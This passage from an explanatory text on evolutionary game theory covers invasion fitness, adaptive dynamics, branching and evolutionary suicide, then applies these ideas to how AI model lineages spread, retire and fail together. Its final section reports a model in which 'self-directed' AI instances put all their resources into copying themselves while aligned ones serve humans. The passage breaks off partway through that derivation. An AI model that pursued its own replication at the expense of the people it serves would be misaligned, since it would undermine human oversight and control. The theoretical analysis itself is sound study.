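The reproductive number, R₀, is the average number of offspring an individual produces in its lifetime. A resident in the last example has a one in four chance of reaching adulthood and then breeds for two years on average, so R₀ = 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1. For the mutant,

R₀ = 0.25 × 2.4/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.09.

In a constant environment, a mutant has positive invasion fitness exactly when its R₀ is above 1. Metz and Geritz add that for small mutations, invasion fitness is roughly ln R₀ divided by the residents' average age at giving birth. That age is three years here, so the approximation gives 0.029, close to the exact 0.031.

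R₀ does not measure how fast a mutant will spread, because it ignores when the offspring are born. A mutant that leaves 1.2 offspring at age one grows at 0.18 per year, while one that leaves 1.5 at age five grows at 0.08. Both can invade, but the first spreads faster despite leaving fewer offspring.

### Good years and bad years

If the environment fluctuates, growth factors multiply from year to year, so invasion fitness is the average of their logarithms. Suppose that a mutant's numbers triple in a good year and fall to 0.3 of their previous level in a bad one, and that each kind of year is equally likely. The arithmetic mean of the two factors is (3 + 0.3)/2 = 1.65, which looks like rapid growth. But the invasion fitness is

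½ ln 3 + ½ ln 0.3 ≈ −0.053.

One good year and one bad year together multiply the mutant population by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, in either order. This is a factor of about 0.95 per year, the geometric mean. The mutant therefore cannot invade a resident population that holds steady, even though its average number of offspring per year is well above one.

The arithmetic mean correctly predicts the expected number of mutants, which grows about 22,000-fold in twenty years. But with ten good years and ten bad ones, the mutants fall to 35 per cent of their original number. The expected number is high because of rare long runs of good years. Twenty good years in a row have a chance of about one in a million but account for 15 per cent of the expected number. Lewontin and Cohen (1969) pointed out in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that a population's expected size can grow without limit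 while its probability of extinction approaches one.

All this assumes that the mutants have their good and bad years together. If each had its own luck, about half of a large group would do well every year, the group would multiply by about 1.65, and the mutant could invade. (Copies of one AI model may likewise succeed or fail together.)

A type can also gain by spreading its risk, which biologists call bet-hedging. Suppose that half of a mutant's offspring take the gamble and the other half take a safe option with a growth factor of 1. The type as a whole then multiplies by 2 in good years and 0.65 in bad ones. Its arithmetic mean falls from 1.65 to 1.33, but its geometric mean rises from 0.95 to 1.14, so this mutant can invade although neither option could alone.

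Invasion fitness can measure selection on traits that have no direct effect on survival or reproduction. Van Cleve discusses genes that only change how often another gene mutates. In a constant environment, selection favours the lowest possible mutation rate in a large, randomly mating population at equilibrium. In a model where two environments alternate every 50 generations, a lineage that never mutates is badly adapted half the time, and a mutation rate of about one in 50 resists invasion if the two genes are always inherited together.

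Few models of fluctuating environments have an exact formula for invasion fitness. Metz and colleagues recommend estimating it by simulation. *Timing the initiation of sex* does this for rotifers, microscopic aquatic animals, by simulating a resident population over 1,000 seasons. An ordinary count of lifetime offspring cannot replace invasion fitness. If individuals in the example of good and bad years breed once and then die, they leave 1.65 offspring on average, yet the type declines. Metz and Geritz note that mathematicians have extended R₀ to fluctuating environments, but it is then usually no easier to calculate than the growth rate.

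### Surviving the first generations

A mutant with positive invasion fitness can still die out before it becomes common. In the first example, a lone mutant gives birth at a rate of 2.5 and dies at a rate of 2, so its first event is a birth with probability 2.5/4.5 and its death with probability 2/4.5. Let e be the chance that its line eventually dies out. After a birth there are two mutants, and both lines have to die out, so

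e = 2/4.5 + (2.5/4.5)e².

The relevant solution is e = 0.8. The mutant's line therefore has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, which is its invasion fitness of 0.5 divided by its birth rate of 2.5. Bovier and Kraut derive this ratio for mutants in large populations. With a birth rate of 10 and a death rate of 9.5, the invasion fitness is the same, but the chance of survival is only 5 per cent, because faster turnover causes larger random fluctuations in the number of mutants. If the first mutation occurred ten separate times, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one line survived.

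Once a mutant line makes up a small but fixed share of a large population, it is very unlikely to die out by chance. Bovier and Kraut show that the time it takes to reach that share grows only with the logarithm of population size. Reaching 1 per cent takes about twice as long in a population of a million as in one of 10,000, because the line must grow to 10,000 individuals rather than 100, and the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100.

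### Replacing the resident

Invasion fitness describes growth from rarity, and it does not show what happens once the mutant is common. In the first example, suppose that each mutant adds 0.01 to the death rate of other mutants. A population of mutants alone then settles at 150. Whether the old residents can survive depends on how much the mutants harm them:

- If each mutant adds 0.02 to a resident's death rate, a rare resident among 150 mutants grows at 2 − 3 = −1. The residents die out.
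- If each mutant adds only 0.01, a rare resident grows at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Neither type can eliminate the other, and they settle at 50 residents and 100 mutants.

The mutant's invasion fitness is 0.5 in both cases. To predict replacement, we also have to calculate the old resident's invasion fitness in a population of mutants. If both values are positive, each type recovers when rare, which Metz and Geritz call a protected dimorphism.

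Metz and colleagues expected a mutant to replace the resident whenever it can invade and the resident cannot invade in return, except in very contrived cases. *Resident-invader dynamics of similar strategies in fluctuating environments* (Cai and Geritz, 2020) cites two kinds of exception. In one, the types coexist even though the old resident could not return if it became rare. In the other, called "the resident strikes back", the resident population can settle in more than one state. The mutant invades in one state, but its spread shifts the residents to another, where the mutant dies out. Some models therefore include replacement as a separate condition. For example, *Effective growth rates in a periodically changing environment* (2023) uses a condition that rules out coexistence after a successful invasion.

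These complications generally disappear when the mutant is very similar to the resident. Cai and Geritz show that the total population may then fluctuate widely while the mutant's share changes slowly. They also show that the two invasion fitnesses are normally enough to predict the outcome. If only the mutant can invade, it replaces the resident. Evolution by small steps therefore follows the slope of invasion fitness, called the selection gradient, as long as that slope is not zero.

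## Where do small mutations take a continuous trait, and when does the population split?

Many traits can take any value within a range. An animal can be slightly larger or smaller than its neighbours, or put slightly more or less effort into a shared task. Adaptive dynamics is the part of invasion analysis that follows such a continuous trait through a long series of small mutations. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, set out its usual assumptions:

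- Individuals reproduce asexually, and offspring have their parent's trait value unless a mutation changes it.
- Mutations are so rare that the population settles after one of them before the next arrives.
- Mutations are small, and random in direction.
- For any given set of trait values, the population has only one state in which it can settle.

Under these assumptions, nearly everyone has the same trait value, x, most of the time, and evolution consists of one replacement after another.

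A standard example is the continuous snowdrift game, which Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004) analysed in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*. Two neighbours share a porch blocked by snow, and each decides how much to shovel. Both benefit from the total work, but each is burdened only by their own. Hauert (2004), in *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, gives yeast as a biological case. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, so cells that don't make the enzyme can also feed on the product.

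An individual that invests x when its partner invests y earns B(x + y) − C(x), where investments lie between 0 and 1. One example uses the benefit and cost functions

B(z) = −1.4z² + 6z and C(x) = −1.6x² + 4.56x,

where z is the joint investment. Both curves rise more and more slowly as investment increases.

### The selection gradient

A rare mutant that invests y meets only residents, who invest x. If crowding keeps the number of residents constant, the mutant's invasion fitness is its payoff minus a resident's:

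s(y, x) = B(x + y) − C(y) − [B(2x) − C(x)] = (y − x)(1.44 − 2.6x + 0.2y).

The selection gradient, D(x), is the slope of this function in the mutant's trait, taken at the resident's trait:

D(x) = B′(2x) − C′(x) = 1.44 − 2.4x.

It compares what an individual gains from investing slightly more with what the extra investment costs. A mutant identical to the residents has an invasion fitness of zero, so for a small mutation

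s(y, x) ≈ D(x)(y − x).

If D(x) is positive, only mutants that invest more than the residents can invade. They then replace the residents, because the gradient hardly changes over such a small step, so a rare individual with the old trait value would be at a disadvantage among the mutants. For example, a mutant investing 0.55 has an invasion fitness of 0.0125 among residents investing 0.5, while a rare individual investing 0.5 would have an invasion fitness of −0.0055 among mutants investing 0.55.

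The gradient is positive below an investment of 0.6 and negative above it, so small mutations bring any population towards 0.6. If everyone invests x, each earns −4x² + 7.44x, which is highest at x = 0.93. A population that starts there still evolves down to 0.6, and its average payoff falls from 3.46 to 3.02, because an individual that cuts back keeps everything it saves while its partner bears part of the loss.

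### How fast the trait changes

Biologists had often assumed that a trait changes at a rate proportional to its selection gradient. Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution*, derived this rule from individual births and deaths. For one species with one trait, their canonical equation is

dx/dt = ½ × μ(x) × σ²(x) × n(x) × D(x).

Here μ is the fraction of births that produce a mutant, σ² is the variance of the mutational steps, and n is the size of the resident population.

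The derivation multiplies the rate at which mutants appear by their chance of survival and by the distance they move the trait. If each resident gives birth at the rate b, mutants appear at the rate μbn. A mutant that differs from the residents by a small step Δ in the favoured direction has an invasion fitness of about DΔ. As in the previous section, its line survives with a probability equal to its invasion fitness divided by its birth rate, or about DΔ/b. If it survives, it moves the population's trait by Δ, so each such mutation contributes about DΔ²/b on average. Multiplying this by μbn cancels the birth rates. Mutations in the other direction die out, so if steps in both directions are equally likely, only half the variance contributes, which gives the factor of ½.

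A larger favourable mutation is more likely to survive and also moves the trait further, so doubling the typical mutation size makes evolution four times as fast. Suppose that 10,000 individuals play the snowdrift game, one birth in a million produces a mutant, and the typical mutation size is 0.01. The trait's distance from 0.6 then halves about every 580,000 units of time.

The canonical equation describes an average path. Dieckmann and Law simulated the evolution of body size in a predator and its prey as a random walk, with ten runs from each of five starting points. Runs from the same start took different routes, but all tended towards the same pair of body sizes. The equation is a good approximation as long as the runs stay close to their average.

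In a single species with one trait, the factors in front of D(x) affect only the speed of evolution. They can matter more when several species evolve together, because each changes the selection on the others. A predator that evolves quickly may reach an equilibrium with its prey that a slower predator would never reach. Dieckmann and Law therefore warn that the direction of selection on each species is not generally enough to predict where they end up.

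### Reading an invasibility plot

A pairwise invasibility plot shows which mutants can invade which residents. The resident's trait is on the horizontal axis, the mutant's trait is on the vertical axis, and a plus or minus gives the sign of the mutant's invasion fitness. The mutants that can invade a particular resident are those marked plus along the vertical line through that resident's trait.

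Invasion fitness is always zero on the diagonal, where mutant and resident are identical. In the snowdrift game it is also zero on the steep line y = 13x − 7.2, which crosses the diagonal at 0.6. Some vertical lines through the plot give these results:

| Residents invest | Mutants that can invade |
|---|---|
| **0.50** | all that invest more than 0.50 |
| **0.58** | all that invest more than 0.58 or less than 0.34 |
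| **0.60** | all |
| **0.62** | all that invest less than 0.62 or more than 0.86 |
| **0.80** | all that invest less than 0.80 |

Small mutations reach only the strip next to the diagonal. In this game, the plus signs in that strip lie just above the diagonal to the left of 0.6 and just below it to the right, so the trait moves toward 0.6 from either side. A larger mutation could take the trait the other way. For instance, a mutant investing 0.3 could invade residents investing 0.58, even though a series of small downward steps would fail at the start.

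Reflecting the plot in the diagonal swaps resident and mutant. Where the plot and its reflection both have a plus sign at the same point, each type can invade the other, so the pair can coexist. Investments of 0.55 and 0.65 form such a pair, with an invasion fitness of 0.014 in each direction.

### Two tests at a singular strategy

A singular strategy is a trait value at which the selection gradient is zero. Ilan Eshel and Uzi Motro showed in 1981 that resisting invasion and attracting a population from nearby are separate properties, so a singular strategy must be tested for each.

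A singular strategy x* resists nearby mutants if every small mutation lowers fitness, so that invasion fitness has a maximum in the mutant's trait:

∂²s/∂y² < 0 at y = x = x*.

Checking the second derivative of a mutant's fitness with respect to its trait is the ESS test applied only to mutants similar to the resident. In the snowdrift game this derivative is +0.4 at an investment of 0.6, so that investment is a fitness minimum, and mutants that invest slightly more or slightly less can invade.

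Convergence stability, a term that Freddy Bugge Christiansen introduced in 1991, means that small mutations lead towards x* from nearby. The gradient must be positive below x* and negative above it, so it must fall as x increases:

dD/dx = ∂²s/∂x∂y + ∂²s/∂y² < 0 at x*.

The cross-derivative enters because a change in the residents alters the conditions for mutants. Since s is zero all along the diagonal, the condition is equivalent to

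∂²s/∂x² > ∂²s/∂y².

In the snowdrift game these derivatives are 5.2 and 0.4, so the population evolves towards 0.6 even though it is a fitness minimum. This is possible because the fitness curve changes as the population evolves. When residents invest 0.5, mutants that invest slightly more are fitter. When residents invest 0.6, the curve is flat at that point and rises on both sides.

Different benefit and cost functions give all four combinations:

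| Benefit | Cost | x* | ∂²s/∂y² | dD/dx | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4z² + 6z | −1.2x² + 4.56x | 0.45 | −0.4 | −3.2 | **End point:** attracts the population and resists mutants |
| −1.4z² + 6z | −1.6x² + 4.56x | 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.4 | **Branching point:** attracts the population but does not resist mutants |
| 0.5z² + z | 0.8x² + 1.2x | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | **Unreachable:** resists mutants but does not attract the population |
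| −1.4z² + 6z | −3x² + 6.2x | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | **Repeller:** neither attracts the population nor resists mutants |

Hofbauer and Sigmund called unreachable strategies "Garden of Eden" configurations, because a population can use one only if it starts there. With the functions in the table, no mutant can invade a population that invests 0.5, but a population that starts at 0.49 evolves towards zero investment and one that starts at 0.51 towards full investment.

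Geritz and colleagues add two properties: whether the singular strategy can invade nearby residents when rare, and whether pairs of strategies near it can coexist. The four properties allow eight kinds of singular strategy. One kind resists mutants and attracts the population but cannot invade nearby residents, so the population approaches it from one side in ever smaller steps.

### How one type becomes two

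Near a branching point, a mutant on the other side of the singular strategy can invade without eliminating the residents. Suppose that the population has come to contain equal numbers of individuals investing 0.55 and 0.65. Both types then earn the same, and a new mutant investing y has an invasion fitness of

0.2(y − 0.55)(y − 0.65).

This fitness is negative for mutants between the two types and positive for those outside them. A mutant investing 0.7 has a fitness of 0.0015 and can invade, while one investing 0.6 has a fitness of −0.0005 and dies out. The successful mutant replaces the type investing 0.65, which widens the gap, and the process repeats on either side. Hauert notes that with quadratic functions the two branches diverge until they reach the limits of the trait, where one type invests 1 and the other nothing.

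The result is an ordinary two-strategy game with the following payoffs:

| | against full investor | against non-investor |
|---|---|---|
| **Full investor** | 3.44 | 1.64 |
| **Non-investor** | 4.6 | 0 |

After the population splits, about 59 per cent invest fully. Everyone earns 2.69 on average, down from 3.02 before the split. Doebeli and colleagues called this the tragedy of the commune. The split shows how separate cooperators and defectors, which most models assume from the start, can evolve.

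The population does not split if the coefficient of x² in the cost function is −1.2 instead of −1.6. The singular investment is then 0.45, and the 0.2 in the formula for invasion fitness becomes −0.2, so mutants between two coexisting types can invade and the types converge. Sasaki and Okada (2015) showed in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* that even a population of full investors and non-investors can merge in this way. With the altered cost function, these two types would coexist indefinitely if no other strategy were available, with 44 per cent investing fully and everyone earning 2.04. With small mutations, both types evolve towards 0.45, where everyone earns 2.46. Sasaki and Okada concluded that merging is more likely than lasting diversity in these games.

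Changing the linear coefficient of the cost moves the singular investment but affects neither stability test. With the original x² term, populations evolve to zero investment if this coefficient is above 6, and to full investment if it is below 3.6. More complicated functions can combine several outcomes, and Hauert gives an example with both a branching point and a repeller. A population with one trait value cannot cross the repeller, but after a split the upper branch can evolve past it, because the lower branch changes the selection gradient.

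Branching requires invasion fitness to be a nonlinear function of the mutant's trait. In Hawk–Dove it is linear, so every mutant at the mixed equilibrium has zero invasion fitness and selection does not drive the types apart. In the snowdrift game, the benefit and cost curves are nonlinear, so investing 0.6 is different from investing 1 with probability 0.6.

Individuals must also affect one another in at least two ways, such as by depleting two kinds of food. If only one food source limits them, the type that can live on the least food excludes the others, as in the previous section. Geritz and colleagues point out that the number of coexisting types cannot exceed the number of such influences.

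### Specialists and generalists

Geritz and colleagues illustrate repeated branching with a model of three habitat patches. Each patch supports the same number of adults, and their offspring scatter at random among the patches. The trait values that give the best survival in the three patches are −d, 0 and d, and the chance of survival falls off on either side of each optimum in a bell-shaped curve of width w. The adult places in each patch are then filled at random from the survivors.

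The selection gradient is (0 − x)/w², because the average optimum is 0. A population therefore evolves towards the trait value 0, which suits the middle patch best but also allows some survival in the others. This generalist resists nearby mutants only if the variance of the three optima, 2d²/3, is less than w². If d is more than about 1.22 times w, the population branches.

When d is between 1.22 and 2.10 times w, evolution ends with two types. Each has one outer patch to itself, and they share the middle one. When d is above 2.10 times w, a specialist on one outer patch at first coexists with a type that uses the other two patches. This second type then branches, leaving one specialist in each patch. Which outer patch gets its specialist first is random.

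When d is between 1.93 and 2.10 times w, three specialists would be stable if all were present, but a population that starts with one type and evolves by small mutations stops at two. Two identical habitats can therefore contain different numbers of types, even when neither community is evolving toward the other.

### Diversification in *E. coli*

Bacteria suit the theory better than most organisms because they reproduce asexually and form very large populations. In *Experimental Evidence for Sympatric Ecological Diversification Due to Frequency-Dependent Competition in Escherichia coli*, Friesen, Saxer and colleagues (2004) founded twelve populations from one genetically uniform strain. They grew them on a mixture of two foods, glucose and acetate, and repeatedly moved samples to fresh medium for about 1,000 generations.

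All twelve populations came to contain colonies of many sizes, and five had clearly split into two types. Both types used glucose first and then switched to acetate, but one grew better on glucose, while the other switched sooner and grew much better on acetate. When Friesen and colleagues mixed the types in different proportions, each had an advantage when rare, so neither could eliminate the other.

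Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, sequenced DNA from three populations that had split in the same way, using both types and frozen samples from earlier in the experiment. Independent populations had often acquired mutations in the same genes, sometimes at the same position. The order in which mutations spread suggested that one type had changed the conditions in the culture, which allowed the other to invade.

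Rosenzweig, Sharp and colleagues (1994) found in *Microbial Evolution in a Simple, Unstructured Environment* that *E. coli* can diversify even when glucose is the only food supplied. One of their populations contained three types that coexisted stably because some bacteria released acetate and glycerol, which gave others the additional foods that coexistence requires.

These experiments are good evidence that competition can split a population living in a single container. The evidence for a branching point is less direct. Friesen and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that branching was a plausible explanation, but a population can also split when one mutation of large effect produces a type that coexists with its ancestor. To distinguish the two, biologists would have to show that the population first evolved towards a fitness minimum and then diverged in small steps.

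### Objections to the small-mutation approach

Waxman and Gavrilets (2005) reviewed the method in *20 Questions on Adaptive Dynamics*, and Barton and Polechová (2005) criticised it in *The Limitations of Adaptive Dynamics as a Model of Evolution*. The main objections concern the size of mutations, the speed of divergence and sexual inheritance.

The theory depends on small mutations, but selection at a branching point barely acts on them. In the snowdrift game, a mutant that differs from 0.6 by 0.01 has an invasion fitness of 0.2 × 0.01² = 0.00002. With a birth rate of 1, its line would have a one in 50,000 chance of surviving. In a population of 10,000, a mutant with no advantage has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over by luck, so drift outweighs selection this weak. A mutation of 0.1 has an invasion fitness of 0.002, which is enough to matter, but it covers a tenth of the trait's range.

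Branching disappears if mutations become infinitely small, because two types can coexist only in a region around the singular strategy about as wide as a typical mutation, and this region shrinks to a point. Geritz and colleagues therefore assume mutations that are small but not infinitesimal. The canonical equation can describe a population's approach to a branching point, but determining what happens there requires other calculations.

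Divergence also starts slowly. When the two branches invest 0.59 and 0.61, the selection gradient on each has magnitude 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, compared with 0.72 in a population that invests 0.3. With the mutation rate and population size used earlier, and ignoring drift, the gap between them would take about 40 million time units to grow from 0.02 to 1. Mutations ten times as large would shorten this to about 400,000.

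The results still hold when some of the assumptions do not. In the simulations by Geritz and colleagues, new mutants often arrived before the population had settled, and branching still occurred. The predictions also held fairly well with larger mutations. But the simulations calculated the number of each type from an equation and removed types that fell below a threshold, so they did not test whether drift could prevent branching.

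Simulations of the snowdrift game include drift. In the version that Sasaki and Okada describe, randomly chosen individuals compare payoffs and sometimes imitate one another, with occasional small mutations. In Hauert's simulations of the game, populations branch as predicted. Frequent mutations help populations branch, because small differences can accumulate into a wide range of trait values for selection to act on. Large populations also help. Among ten million individuals, a mutant with a fitness of 0.00002 is 200 times as likely to succeed as it would be by luck alone.

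Large mutations can also produce diversity that the theory misses. Hauert and Doebeli (2021), in *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, studied social dilemmas in which individuals interact only with their neighbours. The small-mutation analysis suggested that this would suppress branching, yet simulated populations often diversified by other routes, in which a larger mutation or a lucky run of small ones crossed a range of unfavourable trait values. (Fine-tuning an AI model can likewise produce a large change in a chosen direction.)

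Sexual inheritance is a more basic obstacle to splitting. If high and low investors mate at random, many of their offspring invest intermediate amounts, so mating recreates the types that selection removes. When many genes affect the trait, mating also breaks up the gene combinations that produce the extremes. At a fitness minimum, the population may then develop a wide spread of trait values instead of splitting into two groups.

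Geritz and colleagues suggest applying the theory to variants of a gene instead of to individuals. A rare variant is almost always paired with the common one, so its invasion fitness is the growth rate of individuals that carry one copy of each. The variants can then branch as asexual types do. If individuals with both variants have intermediate trait values, selection acts against them, which gives an advantage to animals that choose mates with traits similar to their own.

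Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999) simulated this last step in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*. Many genes determined the animals' ecological trait, and others determined how strongly the animals preferred similar or different mates. A preference for similar mates evolved, and the population split into two groups that rarely interbred. This result depends on how much being choosy reduces a female's number of offspring. In the model, waiting for a suitable mate did not reduce it, but a large enough reduction would favour mating with anyone available.

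Waxman and Gavrilets concluded that adaptive dynamics offers useful approximations, but its conclusions hold only under certain restrictions. Biologists can use the selection gradient and the stability tests to find the trait values towards which selection pushes a population. In a sexual species, a branching point is a reason to expect selection against intermediate types, but predicting whether separate species will form requires a genetic model. When several traits evolve together, even convergence stability can depend on how often each trait mutates and by how much.

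### Evolution to extinction

The theory also assumes that a small change in the trait changes the settled population only slightly. When this assumption fails, successful mutants can drive the population they invade to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

Consider animals that defend themselves as a group. There are N thousand residents, each putting an effort x into the defence. A mutant that puts in an effort y instead grows at the rate

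2xN − N² − 0.48 − 0.2y.

The group's total effort raises every animal's growth rate by 2xN, while crowding lowers it by N² and other causes of death lower it by 0.48. A mutant's own effort, y, lowers its growth rate by a further 0.2y. A single animal makes no noticeable difference to the group's defence, so a mutant that contributes less saves effort and loses almost no protection. When the resident population is at equilibrium, the mutant's invasion fitness is 0.2(x − y), so the selection gradient is −0.2 at every level of effort.

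If everyone's effort is 1, the population settles at about 1,570 animals. As effort evolves downwards, the population shrinks to about 1,290 at an effort of 0.9 and 930 at 0.81. A mutant with an effort of 0.79 then has an invasion fitness of 0.004 and spreads. But a population needs an average effort of at least 0.8 to sustain itself at any size. Once mutants make up more than half the population, average effort falls below 0.8, deaths exceed births, and both mutants and residents die out.

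The collapse has to be sudden. If the population shrank smoothly to zero as its effort fell, the last residents would be so few that a mutant among them would be almost alone. A mutant that could not sustain a population by itself would then have negative invasion fitness and could not spread. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Evolutionary Suicide*, Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) therefore treat a discontinuous jump to extinction as a requirement. In this example, the collapse cannot be predicted from the selection gradient or its slope, so a modeller has to check separately that the population survives each step.

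*Competitive Fates of Bacterial Social Parasites* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2003) reports related extinctions in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather and cooperate to form spores. Cheater strains form few spores on their own but do well when mixed with cooperative cells. Fiegna and Velicer put mixtures of the two through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency without much effect on the total population, and some died out while the cooperators survived. In other mixtures, the cheaters spread until too few cooperators were left to form spores, and the whole population went extinct.

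## What changes when agents are copied and retired by someone else's decision?

In the models so far, a strategy's payoff determines how fast it spreads, either through its users' offspring or through agents who switch to it. The number of AI agents depends instead on people's decisions. A company starts more copies of a model when customers bring more work than the existing copies can handle, shuts copies down when demand falls, and can withdraw the model altogether. A payoff matrix can still describe how the agents fare against one another, but it no longer determines how many of each there are.

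### What to count

Suppose that two models, A and B, negotiate purchases for their users, and that each query to a model starts one negotiation. A's share of the population depends on the unit:

| | Model A | Model B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instances (running copies)** | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| **Queries per hour** | 5,000 | 2,000 | 71% |
| **Chips in use** | 800 | 400 | 67% |

The payoff formula (Ax)ᵢ treats the shares as chances of meeting each kind of opponent, so the right unit here is the negotiation, and A's share is 71 per cent. Computing power is a better unit for tracking which model is gaining resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an instance as the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances.

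A running instance of a model passes nothing on to the next. If a company shuts down an instance at night, it can start an identical one in the morning from the stored weights, the numbers that training produced. The unit that inherits is the model lineage, which is a model together with the versions derived from it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats the training of a single model as development, comparable to the growth of one organism. Selection acts between trained models, when developers choose which to keep, copy or build on.

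For the replicator–mutator equation to describe lineages, Dalla Riva requires that:

- each model stays fixed while it is in use;
- its expected fitness depends only on its own performance, not on the shares of other lineages;
- its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness;
- its descendants resemble it, apart from random changes with given probabilities;
- the next state of the population depends only on the current one.

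The condition on fitness rules out games such as Hawk–Dove, in which a Hawk's payoff depends on the share of Hawks. Under this condition, each lineage has a fixed quality, and the best lineage that mutation can reach tends to win. Dalla Riva thinks the approximation can still hold if a lineage's fitness depends mildly on the other lineages, but not if the dependence is strong enough to change the ranking of the lineages. Rapid changes in the tasks that models face would also make it fail. Dalla Riva finds the conditions more plausible in laboratory populations of small models than in the commercial market.

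Developers also borrow techniques from one another. Dalla Riva considers this harmless because it only speeds up the search for the same target, but the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that free borrowing between lineages tangles the lines of descent, and natural selection then explains less of the result. Engineers may also replace a design entirely instead of varying it slightly. Borrowing could therefore make the path quite unlike ordinary evolution even if Dalla Riva's prediction about the end point still holds.

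### Adoption as fitness

A lineage grows when more users and developers adopt it, so its fitness is the growth rate of adoption. Their choices work as a revision protocol, except that users do the switching, not the agents. If we know the rate at which users of model i move to model j, we can subtract each model's departures from its arrivals to get the mean dynamic for the models' shares.

As before, how a model spreads depends on the kind of protocol its users follow. People who copy their colleagues' choice are imitators, and a model that nobody uses cannot spread among them. Developers who test every model on a list can adopt a new one on the day of its release. Many users never choose and keep the company's default model, so the company can move all of them with a single decision.

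Users compare the benefits that they themselves receive. Let uᵢ be the benefit of using model i, including its price, speed and reliability. If users imitate in proportion to the difference in benefit, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where ū is the average benefit. This is the replicator equation with u in place of the agents' payoff. The two versions agree only if the difference between benefit and payoff is the same for every model.

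In the earlier stag hunt, Stag earns 4x when a share x of agents hunt stag, and Hare always earns 3. If the model that hunts stag costs its user 0.5 more per encounter, its users receive 4x − 0.5, so Stag does better only while fewer than 12.5 per cent of agents hunt hare, instead of 25 per cent. If the extra cost is 1.5, users of Stag receive at most 2.5, so they switch to Hare even when every agent hunts stag.

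The payoff from an agent's behaviour may also go to somebody other than the agent. A shop that adopts a hard-bargaining agent counts its own profit and ignores what its customers lose. To predict which agents will be adopted, a modeller has to write the payoff matrix using the payoffs to whoever chooses the agent.

### Retirement and return

Providers usually retire a model by announcing a date after which it will no longer answer requests and naming a successor. Suppose that model i retires on that date, and that a fraction a of its users move to the recommended model j. Their shares change at once:

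xᵢ → 0 and xⱼ → xⱼ + axᵢ.

If the old model had 40 per cent of the population and the successor 10 per cent, and three quarters of the old model's users follow the recommendation while the rest spread over the remaining models, the successor jumps to 40 per cent. This can happen even if the successor's payoff was no higher than any other model's.

A provider may retire a successful model for reasons unrelated to its payoff, for example because it is expensive to run or because the provider needs the chips for a newer one. Retirement removes the whole type on one day, so we can't represent it in the replicator equation by subtracting a constant from the type's payoffs, as we could for a higher death rate among Hawks. The equation applies only between retirements. A modeller has to follow it up to each retirement, change the shares by hand and start again from the new state.

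The usual revision protocols assume that people respond to current conditions, but users who know in advance when a model will be retired may leave it while it still serves them better than any other.

Under the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, but a provider that has kept a retired model's weights can return it to service unchanged years later. Its earlier success is a poor guide to how it will do, because the other models have changed in the meantime. Its invasion fitness has to be recalculated against the current residents, and this test applies only if the provider brings it back at a small share, because invasion analysis assumes that the newcomer is rare.

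### Crossing a barrier overnight

In an invented example, every agent in a market hunts stag, which keeps out Hare mutants as long as they make up less than one quarter of the population. A provider that runs 30 per cent of the agents replaces their model overnight with a successor that hunts hare. Stag now earns 2.8 and Hare earns 3, as when two groups of hunters merged in the earlier example. The remaining Stag users now have a reason to switch, though any of them would have lost by switching the day before. If they imitate in proportion to the payoff gap, Hare's share rises from 30 to 50 per cent in about 1.7 units of time and to 90 per cent in about 3.

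The provider could reverse its decision, but only for its own agents. If Hare has reached 60 per cent when it does so, restoring the old model leaves Hare at 30 per cent, which is still too high. The provider has to act before Hare's total share passes 55 per cent, which takes about 1.9 units of time.

A smaller replacement can do lasting damage if the provider's users cannot leave. Suppose the provider runs only 20 per cent of the agents and replaces them all with Hare players. Stag still earns more, 3.2 against 3, so ordinary Hare mutants would die out, but these remain because the provider keeps running them. Hare can then take over if just another 5 per cent of the population switches to it for some other reason.

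Two providers with 15 per cent each pose no threat to Stag separately, since Stag would still earn 3.4 if one of them switched. But both may have built their products on the same underlying model, and retiring that model could make them switch on the same day. The relevant share is therefore the underlying model's, not each provider's.

Mass replacement can also get a population out of a bad equilibrium. Rare Stag mutants cannot spread among agents that hunt hare. But if providers switched 80 per cent of the agents to Stag at once, Stag would earn 3.2, and the other users would have a reason to switch too.

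### Failures that reach every copy

Copies of one model share their weights and often their servers, so a single fault can affect all of them. If 10,000 copies share a 2 per cent risk of failure in each period, in most periods none fail, but when a failure comes it eliminates them all. The lineage is likely to be gone after a hundred periods. Its average growth is a poor guide to its survival, as it was for the earlier mutants that all had their good and bad years at the same time.

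Agents are already copied in large numbers. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026.

Copies with the same weights can still choose different actions. If a model plays Hawk one time in three and each copy randomizes independently, the population can hold a steady mixture of one third Hawks. If all the copies base their choice on the same signal, the whole population switches between Hawk and Dove.

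### Human repair as a hedge

Lo and Zhao ask whether shared failures could give AI lineages an evolutionary reason to benefit people. In their model, an aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more copies. In a normal cycle of training and deployment, a self-directed instance produces m copies and an aligned one produces m(1 − c). With probability p, a shock hits every instance of the lineage, and any instance that nobody restores is lost.

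Take the simplest case, in which humans restore only aligned instances and AI systems cannot repair themselves. Each restored instance leaves h copies. If a share f of the lineage's instances are aligned, its long-run growth rate is

p ln(fh) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf)).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to

f = p/c,

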